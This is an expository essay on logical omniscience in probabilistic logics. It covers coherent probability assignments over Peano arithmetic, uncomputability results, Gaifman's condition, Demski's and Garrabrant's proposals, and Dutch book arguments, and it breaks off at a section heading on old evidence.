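# Logical omniscience in probabilistic logics, and the proposals that answer it

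## Probabilities for sentences, and what logical omniscience demands

Logical omniscience is the property of believing, or being certain of, every logical consequence of what one accepts. No person has it, but the standard rules of probability and the standard logic of belief both require it. For example, most people who haven't computed the 87,653rd digit in the decimal expansion of pi would put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten, which seems sensible. But this estimate violates the standard rules of probability whatever the digit is, because they allow only 0 or 1 here.

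### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a known program. One observer cannot predict the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. Her uncertainty is empirical. She has to look at the coin to remove it, and Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence) then determines how far her opinion should move. A second observer knows both the input and the program but has not had time to work out what the program does. It might, for example, report whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. Her uncertainty is logical because it concerns what follows from facts she already has, and she could remove it by reasoning alone.

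Real problems usually mix the two. To test a hypothesis, a Bayesian needs the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis, and to find it she must know what the hypothesis implies. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses this point to show how heavily Bayesian reasoning relies on logical omniscience. Physicists regularly face equations that are too hard to solve, so they cannot work out everything their hypotheses imply.

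Logical omniscience matters in practice. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, imagine someone who wants to know which of two algorithms will run faster on a particular dataset without spending the time to run both. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention computer security, where analysts reason about adversaries who cannot factor a large number. The factors follow logically from the number, so a logically omniscient adversary would already know them, and there would be no point in analysing a cipher that relies on their being hard to find.

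### Sentences, theories and coherent assignments

A sentence is a complete statement in a formal language, such as "1+1=2" or "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them, and its members are its theorems. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The best-known rule is modus ponens, by which B follows from A and "if A then B".

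The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms govern zero, the successor operation (adding one), addition and multiplication, and they include induction: if zero has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. If S means "successor of", then 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). The second turns S0 + S0 into S(S0 + 0), and the first turns that into SS0, so 1+1=2 is a theorem.

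Arithmetic can settle the digits of pi, even though pi is not a whole number, because programs can compute those digits, and logicians can code a program and the step-by-step record of its run as whole numbers. "This program halts with output 7" then becomes a sentence of arithmetic. If the program does halt with output 7, the record of the run supplies a proof. The same goes for every computation that finishes. Let D be the sentence that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Either D or its negation is a theorem of PA, although the proof may be long and nobody may have written it down.

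Now for the probabilities. A *coherent assignment* for a theory gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1 and obeys two rules:

1. If A is a theorem, then P(A) = 1.
2. If it is a theorem that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The familiar properties of probability follow quickly, as Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, show for a richer logic. A and not-A exclude each other, and "A or not-A" is a theorem, so P(not-A) = 1 − P(A). Next, suppose that A entails B, meaning that "if A then B" is a theorem. Then A and not-B exclude each other, and rule 2 gives

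P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B).

No probability exceeds 1, so the right-hand side is at most 1. Therefore P(A) ≤ P(B), which means that a sentence is never more probable than a sentence it entails.

This condition is harmless in most applications, but it requires a coherent reasoner to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of pi as of 1+1=2. Suppose the digit is a 7, as D says. Then D is a theorem, and so is "if 1+1=2 then D", since an implication is provable whenever its second half is. So P(1+1=2) ≤ P(D), and because the left side is 1, P(D) must also be 1. If the digit is not a 7, the negation of D is a theorem and P(D) is 0. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

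A truth table shows where the demand for logical omniscience comes from. A reasoner might not have noticed that one sentence, A, entails another, B.

| A | B | Before noticing the entailment | After deleting the excluded row |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| true | false | 0.20 | deleted |
| false | true | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| false | false | 0.32 | 0.40 |

At first P(A) is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 and P(B) is 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.48, so A is more probable than B even though A entails B. The entailment rules out the second row. Deleting that row and scaling up the other three so that they sum to 1 changes P(A) to 0.50 and P(B) to 0.60. However the rows are scaled, B will be at least as probable as A, because A is now true only in the first row, while B is true in the first and the third.

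If A is "1+1=2" and B is D, and the digit is still assumed to be a 7, then someone who gives D a probability of 0.1 assigns 0.1 to the first row, 0.9 to the second and 0 to the other two. Deleting the second row leaves all the probability on the first, so the probability of D rises to 1. A person deletes rows one at a time as she finds proofs, but coherence requires her to make every deletion at the outset, including those that depend on proofs nobody will ever find.

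Weakening rule 1 so that it assigns certainty only to obvious theorems does not remove logical omniscience, because rule 2 also depends on what is provable. Suppose D is a theorem. Then it is also a theorem that not-D and not-D are not both true, so rule 2 yields P(not-D or not-D) = 2 × P(not-D). Anyone who gives "not-D or not-D" the same probability as not-D must therefore set P(not-D) to 0. A repair has to deal with additivity as well as certainty.

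A reasoner also can't keep the other rules and just assign an intermediate probability where she is ignorant. LessWrong's entry shows this with the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Suppose she assigns probability 0.5 each to "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even". One of these sentences is provably false, so it entails everything, including the sentence that she will win a billion dollars. By the inequality above, her probability of winning is then at least 0.5, and she should value the prospect at at least half a billion dollars. This absurd result depends on giving a refutable sentence positive probability and on applying the inequality to every entailment, known or unknown. Since 0.5 is plainly the reasonable probability, the inequality must be weakened.

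Coherence allows probabilities between 0 and 1 for sentences that are neither provable nor refutable, and PA has such sentences if it is consistent. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of all the complete and consistent extensions of the theory, each of which settles every sentence. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore describe coherence as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach after thinking forever. This is an attractive description of where thinking might end up, but the people in the room with the digit of pi need guidance before then.

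### The same demand on yes-or-no belief

The problem also arises without degrees of confidence. Philosophers met it in the logic of knowledge and belief that the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). On his approach, a person believes a sentence when it is true in every possible world compatible with what she believes. A logical truth is true in every possible world, so she believes it. If she believes both A and "if A then C", then C is also true in every world compatible with what she believes, so she believes C too.

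A belief operator is *normal* if it includes every theorem and is closed under modus ponens. The name comes from "normal modal logics", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) defines by corresponding conditions. Together, the two conditions on belief give the counterpart of the probability inequality. If A entails C, then "if A then C" is a theorem, so someone whose belief operator is normal believes it; if she also believes A, then by modus ponens she believes C. If she accepts the axioms of PA, she therefore believes whichever of D and not-D is true, because the proof uses only finitely many axioms and she believes every line of it, however long it is.

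Hintikka recognized the difficulty before it had a name. He wrote that if someone knows p, and q follows from p, it is "clearly inadmissible" to infer that he knows q, since he may not see the connection. His first reply was to reinterpret the logic. On this account, a person who knows p but says he does not know q holds an "indefensible" position rather than an inconsistent one, meaning that he would have to give it up if he were shown the argument from p to q.

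Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues against this reply. If "indefensible" means that there is an argument the person would accept, it does not match the logic, because some entailments involve sentences too long for any physical being to parse, and some people reject certain classical rules of inference on principle. If it means only that a proof exists, it matches exactly but gives no justification, because the closure of knowledge under proof is what needed justifying. The objection succeeds against indefensibility as a defence of the rules, but not against the more modest use of the same logic to describe what is implicit in someone's information, which is enough for many computer scientists.

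Hintikka later revised his own approach. His *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1989, reprinting a 1975 paper) grants that it is obviously mistaken to suppose that "everyone knows all the logical consequences of what he knows". Its remedy is to allow more worlds. A person with limited powers of analysis may have to consider worlds that look possible but contain a hidden contradiction. If a theorem is false in one of those worlds, she need not believe it.

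Impossible worlds avoid logical omniscience, but they arguably allow too much. Halpern and Pucella compare them with three other devices, which are listing the sentences a person knows, requiring her to be aware of a sentence before she can know it, and equating knowledge with the output of some algorithm. In their most permissive versions, all four have the same power. For any finite list of sentences, there is a model in which the person knows exactly those sentences. She might know "A and C" without knowing A, so no principle about knowledge holds in general. The four devices differ in power only when the person must treat some consistent world as possible, a restriction that matters particularly once probabilities are added. Omniscience is therefore easy to avoid, but it is hard to do so and still say how a person with limited reasoning ability should reason.

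Logical omniscience can be partial. Jago lists seven closure conditions, among them that anyone who knows A knows every sentence logically equivalent to A, and that anyone who knows A knows "A or C" for any C. Closure under entailment is the strongest and implies the others, but a logic can drop it and keep some of the weaker ones, as with the neighbourhood operators described later.

### Computable and limit-computable

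People are not omniscient because they lack time. Whether a machine with unlimited time could do better depends on two notions from computability theory. A quantity is *computable* if some program can calculate it to any requested precision and then halt. The digits of pi are computable because a program can return the digit at any given position. This includes the googolth digit, though no physical machine could finish calculating it by any known method. A quantity is *limit-computable* if a program's successive guesses approach it, but there is in general no way to tell how close the current guess is. The usual example is whether a given program will ever halt. A second program can start with the guess "never", run the first one step by step, and switch to "halts" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right for every program. But someone who reads "never" after a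 million steps cannot tell whether it is final, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide the question in all cases.

An assignment of probabilities P is limit-computable if a program can take a sentence A and a number n and return an estimate that converges to P(A) as n grows. No coherent assignment for PA is computable, for reasons that the next section gives, but some are limit-computable. However, Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* that convergence does not constrain any particular estimate. A program could give D a probability of 0.99, then 0.003, then 0.6, and settle on 0 or 1 only when it finishes computing the digit. Its limit could still be coherent, even though the people in the room reasoned better when they gave D one chance in ten.

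## Why no computer can hold these probabilities

In a series of papers beginning in 1956, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed two conditions for an inductive logic, a system that uses probabilities on sentences to measure how well evidence supports a hypothesis. Its language should be rich enough to state the hypotheses of empirical science, and its probabilities should be accessible, so that the system could serve as the design for a "learning machine". Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, take the first condition to require at least the language of arithmetic, a modest requirement given that much of physics needs real and complex analysis. They take the second to require computable probabilities, and they prove that no coherent assignment meets both conditions. A computer can still assign coherent probabilities in a language less expressive than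 that of arithmetic.

### Propositional logic: slow but possible

Propositional logic builds sentences out of basic ones, such as p, q and r, with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". It has no numbers and no way to say "every". Its theorems are the tautologies, the sentences such as "p or not-p" that are true on every row of their truth tables.

A coherent probability assignment for this logic can take very little computation. One such assignment uses a single row of the truth table, say the one on which every basic sentence is true, and gives probability 1 to whatever is true on that row and 0 to everything else. Every tautology then gets 1, and the probabilities of two mutually exclusive sentences add up as they should, because the sentences are never both true on that row. A program can evaluate a sentence on one row in about the time it takes to read the sentence. But a reasoner with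 these probabilities is as certain of p as of "p or not-p", although logic alone gives no reason to believe p.

Suppose, then, that only tautologies may get probability 1. One way to arrange this is to treat all rows of the truth table as equally likely, so that P(A) is the share of rows on which A is true. With three basic sentences, "p or q or r" is true on seven of the eight rows and gets 0.875. Anyone who can tell whether P(A) is exactly 1 can then tell whether A is a tautology, and that problem is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in coNP if a short piece of evidence can quickly confirm every "no", and here the evidence is a row on which A is false. "Complete" means that every other problem in coNP translates quickly into this one. A fast test for tautologies would therefore show that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.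 Nobody knows of such a test. The obvious method is to check every row, but 300 basic sentences have 2^300 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Rough values are much easier to compute. If a program draws 10,000 rows at random, the fraction on which A is true will usually be within one percentage point of P(A). But the program cannot distinguish a sentence that is true on every row from one that is false on a single row. Sampling also stops working if the reasoner accepts a premise that is true on very few rows, because random draws will almost never include one of them.

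So far the only obstacle is time, because the table is finite and a computer that runs long enough can always complete it. This doesn't hold for arithmetic, which has no finite table to complete.

### Arithmetic: no program at all

A proof that no coherent assignment for PA is computable has to exclude every possible choice of probabilities for the sentences that PA leaves open. Mercier and colleagues explain their result informally by pointing out that a coherent assignment must give 1 to every theorem of PA, and no program can decide which sentences are theorems. This isn't a proof, because an assignment might not need to identify the theorems to give them all 1. The one-row assignment above gives 1 to every tautology without identifying the tautologies, because it also gives 1 to many other sentences. A clever choice of probabilities for the sentences PA leaves open might conceivably do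 the same for arithmetic.

Suppose that a program computes a coherent assignment P for PA to any precision. A second program goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order and, for each one, chooses either the sentence or its negation, as follows.

1. Let C be the conjunction of the choices made so far. At the start there are none, and P(C) counts as 1.
2. Take the next sentence, A. Since C is equivalent to "(C and A) or (C and not-A)", and the two halves exclude each other, P(C) = P(C and A) + P(C and not-A). P(C) is above 0, so at least one of the halves is too.
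3. Compute both halves to finer and finer precision until one of them is certainly above 0, for example because the estimate is 0.003 and the error is at most 0.001. Choose A or not-A accordingly.
4. Go back to step 1 with the longer conjunction.

Step 3 always ends because the program only has to find a half that is positive. It doesn't have to confirm that a half is exactly 0, which it couldn't do at any finite precision.

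The program's choices never contradict PA. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of them, so PA would refute their conjunction, and that conjunction would have probability 0. But the program kept the probability of every such conjunction above 0. For the same reason, it never chooses the negation of a theorem. The program has therefore computed a complete and consistent extension of PA, even if most of the probabilities P assigned were intermediate.

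No program can do that, as Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser showed in the 1930s. Gödel's argument assumed slightly more than the consistency of the theory, and Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. Here is a short modern version of the proof. Let X be the supposed extension, and let d be a program that takes the code of any program e and checks whether X contains the sentence "program e, run on its own code, outputs 0". If X contains it, d outputs 1, and otherwise d outputs 0. Now run d on its own code, and let S be the sentence "program d, run on its own code, outputs 0".

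- If X contains S, then d outputs 1. PA can prove this from the record of the run, so PA refutes S, and X is inconsistent.
- If X does not contain S, then d outputs 0. PA can prove that too, so S is a theorem missing from X.

Both cases are impossible, so neither X nor the program that computed P can exist.

A small change to d shows that no program can estimate P even crudely for every sentence, whereas in propositional logic only exact certainty was hard to compute. Given any program that outputs an estimate of P for every sentence, let d output 1 when the estimate for the sentence about e is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If d, run on its own code, outputs 1, then S is refutable and P(S) is 0, although the estimate was at least 0.5. If d outputs 0, then S is a theorem and P(S) is 1, although the estimate was below 0.5. So every program that estimates a coherent assignment for PA is wrong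 by at least 0.5 about some sentence.

No program can even supply lower bounds that rise towards the true value of P(A) for every A, such as 0.2 and then 0.35, because it would make P computable. Running the program on not-A as well would give upper bounds on P(A), since P(A) = 1 − P(not-A). For example, a lower bound of 0.6 on P(not-A) is an upper bound of 0.4 on P(A). The two bounds would close in on P(A), and the program could stop when the gap was as small as required. The same argument rules out a program that supplies only upper bounds.

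### Assignments that a program can approach

Coherent limit-computable assignments exist. The simplest comes from Lindenbaum's construction, which goes through a list of all sentences and keeps each one that is consistent with PA and the sentences already kept. If a sentence is not consistent with them, the construction keeps its negation. The kept sentences form a complete, consistent extension of PA, and assigning probability 1 to every sentence in it and 0 to every other sentence is coherent.

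No program can decide whether a sentence is consistent with PA, but a program can treat each sentence as consistent until it finds a contradiction. Its verdict on the first sentence changes at most once. Its verdict on the second can change up to three times: once while the first verdict stands, again when a change in the first verdict resets it, and once more after that. The verdict on the nth sentence changes at most 2^n − 1 times, so every verdict is eventually final.

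This assignment is useless as a starting point for learning, because conditioning on a sentence with probability 1 changes nothing and conditioning on one with probability 0 is undefined. Mercier and colleagues fix this by averaging several extensions. For example, we can add a predicate for "white" to the language and build one extension from PA plus "swan 3 is white" and another from PA plus "swan 3 is not white". If each has weight 0.5, seeing swan 3 eliminates one and changes the probabilities of other sentences the two disagree on. The average is still limit-computable.

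*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski 2012) makes the mixture less arbitrary by building theories at random. The process draws sentences forever from a simple grammar that makes long sentences less likely, and adds each one to a list unless it contradicts the sentences already there. P(A) is the chance that A ever joins the list. Every theorem is eventually drawn and accepted, since it cannot contradict the list, and a refutable sentence never joins. For each remaining sentence, either it or its negation eventually joins. The addition rule follows because once "A or B" is on the list, not-A and not-B cannot both join, so at least one of A and B will. Placing the axioms of PA on the list before the first draw makes the assignment coherent for PA.

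To estimate P(A), Demski's program runs the process many times, stopping each run when A or not-A appears. It searches for contradictions for a limited time, which increases from one run to the next. The share of runs that end in A converges to P(A), because every inconsistent list contains a contradiction that a long enough search will find. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains why the program can do no better than converge. An exact run would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts, which a computer can only approximate ever more closely.

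When a proof of A is too long for the current time limit, the program treats A as it would an unprovable sentence and bases its estimate on how well A fits the accepted evidence. Demski expects the estimate for a universal statement to rise as more of its instances turn out true, but he concedes that he can't make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation. A commenter on *Some MIRI workshop stuff*, a LessWrong post about this line of work, doubts that the program's estimates stay reasonable when time is short. The program might establish that the trillionth prime does not end in 0 and still give "it ends in 3" a probability of 0.5, because it added that sentence or its negation just before time ran out. A probability of 0.25 would be sensible, since large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The reply in the same discussion is that random sampling is only one way to calculate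 the prior and that explicit probabilistic reasoning could be used instead. That may well be so, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of any particular estimate.

### Gaifman's condition and the truths of arithmetic

Coherence also doesn't require a generalisation to be probable, even when every instance of it has probability 1. Let Con be the sentence "no number codes a proof of 0=1 from the axioms of PA". If PA is consistent, it can prove every instance of Con by direct checking: 0 does not code such a proof, 1 does not, and so on. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove Con. So a coherent assignment must give probability 1 to every instance, but it may give Con any probability, including 0.

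Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes Gaifman's mixture of complete extensions in terms of models, which makes the gap easier to understand. A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms are true, and P(A) is the chance that A is true in a model drawn at random. Some models contain extra "numbers" besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of these can be a counterexample to Con.

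In 1964 Gaifman proposed a condition that closes the gap:

P(for every x, F(x)) = the limit of P(F(0) and F(1) and ... and F(n)) as n grows.

This is natural if the individuals form a sequence and each one is named by a numeral. "All swans are white" then means the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. It also lets evidence confirm universal hypotheses, which is why Hutter and colleagues build it into their probabilities.

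In arithmetic, however, the condition removes all uncertainty. Mercier and colleagues prove that every coherent assignment for PA that satisfies it gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The proof starts with simple sentences and proceeds to more complicated ones.

- *Sentences that a finite calculation can check.* PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so coherence alone gives them 1 or 0 correctly.
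- *Universal statements about checkable facts*, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the statement is true, all its instances have probability 1, so every finite conjunction of them does too, and the limit is 1. If it is false, one instance has probability 0, and so does every conjunction that includes it. The limit is then 0.
- *Existential statements.* "Some x has F" is the negation of "every x lacks F", so its probability is also 1 or 0, and correct.
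- *Statements with more layers of "every" and "some"*, such as "for every n there is a prime p above n such that p+2 is also prime". The instances are simpler sentences that already have the right probabilities, so the same reasoning applies once per layer.

(The theorem as printed has a product where the addition rule should have a sum. Its proof also relies on PA alone for the simplest existential statements, which works for the true ones, but the false ones need Gaifman's condition as well.)

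An assignment that matches truth is undefinable in arithmetic, which is a much stronger limitation than being uncomputable. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out the code numbers of exactly the true sentences. If some formula True(x) did, Gödel's technique for self-reference would produce a sentence L that holds exactly when True(x) fails for L's own code number, so L would be true exactly if it were not true. Limit-computable assignments are definable, because a formula can describe the program's guesses and what they converge to, so no assignment that matches truth is limit-computable. A program with a halting oracle could not compute one either, nor could a program with a stronger oracle for programs that consult the first, or with any oracle reached by repeating this step finitely many times.

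In *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), Gaifman and Snir accepted certainty about arithmetic. Their arithmetical symbols always refer to the ordinary numbers, so every arithmetical truth gets probability 1, and the uncertainty concerns empirical predicates added to the language. They knew that the resulting probabilities were undefinable, so they counted an assignment as definable if its values are definable on simple empirical sentences without "every" or "some", such as "swan 50 is white and swan 51 is not". Those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic, which was to express more complex hypotheses. The objection seems right for Putnam's purposes, because the simple sentences' values can determine the others without anybody being able to work them out. Admitting only arithmetical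 sentences with up to some fixed number of layers of "every" and "some" would restore definability, but it would restore computability only for sentences in which each "every" and "some" has a finite bound.

Defining coherence by provability in PA, as the two rules of a coherent assignment do, avoids the problem. Deleting Gaifman's condition from the rules is not enough. If the rules cover only models in which every individual has a name in the language, the condition still follows from the other rules, as Mercier and colleagues also prove.

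### Properties that exclude each other

Requiring certainty only about true Π1 sentences is still too strong. These are true universal statements whose instances can each be checked, such as Goldbach's conjecture if it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues note in *Logical Induction* that no assignment can be coherent, limit-computable and certain of every true Π1 sentence.

We can see why by giving the program d a halting oracle. It can then calculate any limit-computable P to a given precision, because asking whether the guesses will ever again move by more than 0.1 amounts to asking whether a search halts. Suppose that P also gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. "This program never halts" is a Π1 sentence, since it means that for every number t the program is still running after t steps. So whenever the oracle correctly answers "never", P gives that answer probability 1. By coherence,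 P then gives probability 1 to the true outcome of any completed run with the oracle, as it did for ordinary completed runs. This leads to the same contradiction as before, because d calculates P(S) and does the opposite, yet P must give probability 1 to what d did.

Gaifman's condition also conflicts with *non-dogmatism*, the requirement that every sentence the theory does not refute gets positive probability. If PA is consistent, it does not refute the negation of Con, so a non-dogmatic assignment gives that negation a probability above 0. But Gaifman's condition gives Con probability 1, so the negation gets 0. Hutter and colleagues value non-dogmatism because no evidence can raise a probability of 0, but they keep Gaifman's condition and settle for a weaker form of non-dogmatism.

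| Assignment | Limit-computable | Non-dogmatic | Meets Gaifman's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Lindenbaum extension of PA | yes | no | no |
| Demski's random theories | yes | yes | no |
| Hutter and colleagues' probabilities | no | in a weaker form | yes |

At a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI safety, Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied whether a reasoner could keep certainty about true Π1 sentences by relaxing coherence. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they assumed only "some plausible coherence properties" and found that computable probabilities that converge on certainty about each true Π1 sentence must converge to arbitrarily low values on some short true Π2 sentences. Π2 sentences have the form "for every x there is a y", like the sentence about pairs of primes above. The reasoner would therefore be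 confidently wrong about some of them, which is hard to accept from a system meant to express ignorance.

This problem differs from the one in Gaifman and Snir's framework. As a commenter on *Some MIRI workshop stuff* observes, Gaifman and Snir's probabilities are undefinable from the outset, whereas Sawin and Demski's theorem concerns probabilities that a program can approach. Garrabrant and colleagues respond to the theorem by giving up certainty about true Π1 sentences. That looks like the smallest loss, since a reasoner may still find an unproved generalisation very likely without ever becoming fully certain of it.

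### Can an uncomputable ideal still guide?

The theory of prediction has a well-known ideal that is uncomputable. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a way of predicting sequences, now known as the universal semimeasure, that gives every computable sequence some probability and favours simpler hypotheses. It predicts as well as any computable method, up to a constant amount of error. Garrabrant and colleagues still treat it as a model of good prediction that a limited reasoner should match given enough time. A coherent assignment of probabilities could serve as a similar ideal for logic.

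Mercier and colleagues reject this for limit-computable probabilities. The program's output never indicates how far its estimate is from the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low, so for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". The same holds for conditional probabilities, which are ratios of two such quantities. They consider the counterargument that statisticians also rely on methods guaranteed only for infinitely large samples. But statisticians usually know how fast those methods converge, and sensible ones distrust a method that converges too slowly for their data.

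No better construction can supply the missing rate. If a program could compute a bound on its remaining error that shrank to zero, one could wait until the bound was small enough and read off the answer. The assignment would then be computable, which the theorem for PA excludes. This rules out using a coherent assignment as a source of numbers. It is a weaker objection to using coherence as a standard of comparison, since one can recognise that a reasoner has violated a known implication without computing any ideal probabilities.

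In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild (2024) argues that a norm of rationality cannot bind bounded agents if no computation could satisfy it. He proves that, on a broad class of spaces, probabilities that obey the addition rule for finite but not infinite lists of mutually exclusive events are never computable, and concludes that rational agents should obey the rule for infinite lists too. By the same reasoning, coherence over PA would not be a norm for anyone.

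A computable replacement is easy to find if it can ignore logical relations, but then there is little point in assigning probabilities to sentences. For future work, Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that B has probability 1 given both A and "if A then B". A reasoner who has learned those two sentences would then have to accept B, but she could still be uncertain about theorems whose proofs she has not seen.

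## Keeping coherence as the ideal and relaxing it for real reasoners

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that anyone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. On this argument, every departure from coherence is a fault, even if no one can avoid them all, so coherence can be the standard for people and computers that will never meet it.

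### A sure loss

The argument uses a rule linking probabilities to prices, which Pettigrew (2020) states in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. Someone who gives X a probability of p should pay any amount below p dollars for a bet that pays $1 if X is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner in an earlier truth table had not noticed that A entails B. She gave A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.48, which leaves 0.52 for not-B. A bookmaker can therefore sell her a bet on A for 59 cents and a bet on not-B for 51 cents, and collect $1.10.

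| A | B | Bet on A pays | Bet on not-B pays | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $1 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| false | true | $0 | $0 | −$1.10 |
| false | false | $0 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| true | false | $1 | $1 | +$0.90 |

The entailment rules out the last row, and on each of the others she loses at least 10 cents.

De Finetti proved a general version of the Dutch book result. Each row of the truth table assigns every sentence a 1 or a 0. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a person's probabilities exactly when those probabilities are not a weighted average of the rows. If the rows are the ones that logic allows, their weighted averages are exactly the coherent assignments, so the person is exposed to a sure loss if and only if their probabilities are incoherent.

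James Joyce gave a parallel argument in 1998 that does not involve money. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square the gap between each probability and the truth (1 or 0) and add up the squares. If A and B are both true, the reasoner's inaccuracy is 0.16 + 0.27 = 0.43. If she had given both sentences a probability of 0.54, her inaccuracy would have been lower in every case that logic allows: 0.42 instead of 0.43 if both are true, 0.50 instead of 0.63 if only B is true, and 0.58 instead of 0.59 if both are false.

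Both arguments are convincing in the cases where Bayesians first used them. Someone estimating a coin's bias from twenty tosses can easily see how all the hypotheses and outcomes are related, so she has no excuse for thinking heads on the first two tosses more probable than heads on the first.

### What the bookmaker knows

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, republished online in 2012) opens with a difficulty that the statistician L. J. Savage had raised. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

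Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and that someone who gives this a probability of 0.1 pays 89 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is not. She loses her money in every logically possible world, so she is irrational according to the Dutch book argument. But the bookmaker only had to look up the digit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the objection that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who lacks a logical fact that he has. We don't call people irrational for losing a bet on a football match to a bookmaker who has already heard the score, because they were just less well informed.

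A defender of the argument can answer that the match might have ended differently, while the digit could not have been anything else. Pettigrew undermines this answer with an example. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so it is impossible that Carmichael was a protégé of the civil rights organiser Ella Baker and Ture was not. Someone who does not know that Carmichael changed his name could still bet that this was so. Her loss is guaranteed, but it shows only that she lacks a piece of information. On Pettigrew's view, a choice is irrational if some alternative is better in every world that the person choosing has not ruled out.

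The fourth row of the truth table is therefore open to the reasoner until she notices that A entails B. On that row she wins 90 cents, and her probabilities are more accurate than the alternative (an inaccuracy of 0.39 against 0.50). So neither argument shows that she is irrational. Both still show what her probabilities would have to be like if she had deleted every row that logic excludes. Some philosophers, such as Declan Smithies, hold that ideal rationality does require logical omniscience.

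### Coherence with what has been proved so far

The natural repair is to apply the rules only to the logical relations that a reasoner has discovered. Garrabrant and colleagues trace proposals of this kind back at least to I. J. Good, who allowed probabilities to change through thinking alone. In Hacking's version, a sentence is *personally possible* for someone if she does not know that it is false. For her, A personally entails B if she knows that "A and not-B" is false, and her probabilities have to respect only these entailments.

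De Finetti's theorem about weighted averages holds for any set of rows, and Pettigrew uses it to work out what this repair requires. Take three sentences A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B".

- Before the reasoner has looked at how the sentences are related, all eight rows are open to her and any probabilities are permissible. She may even give C a lower probability than A.
- Once she sees that C is "A or B", four rows are left. P(C) must now be at least as high as P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum.
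- If she then discovers that A and B exclude each other, three rows are left and P(C) must equal P(A) + P(B).

The addition rule applies in full at the end, but only because she has found the facts on which it depends.

Pettigrew also derives a rule for revising probabilities after such a discovery. The reasoner weights the rows so that they reproduce her current probabilities, deletes the rows she has excluded, and scales up the remaining weights. If she plans to revise in any other way, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her with bets placed before and after the discovery.

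For example, let P(A) = 1/4, P(B) = 2/3 and P(A or B) = 3/4. The weights must be 2/12 for both true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. If she learns that A and B are not both true, she deletes the first weight and divides the others by their sum, 10/12. The new probabilities are 1/10 for A, 6/10 for B and 7/10 for "A or B". If she had never considered "A or B", several sets of weights would fit her opinions, and the rule would allow any new P(A) between 0 and 1/4.

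Hacking did not require anyone to recognise any particular entailment. He thought that even closure under modus ponens could "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge" (quoted in Skipper and Bjerring, *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*). This makes the repair so permissive that someone who gives rain a probability of 0.9 and "rain or snow" a probability of 0.2, because she has never compared the two, breaks no rule.

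Hacking hoped to hold bettors to some standard by limiting the bookmaker's knowledge. A bettor would be at fault if she could lose for certain to someone who knew no more logic than she did. Eells replied that if she is unaware of an incoherence, such a bookmaker must be unaware of it too, so people would be rational as long as they did not notice their mistakes. Eells is right, because Hacking's theory explains why ignorance of a remote digit is excusable but excuses ignorance of the obvious on the same grounds.

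### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

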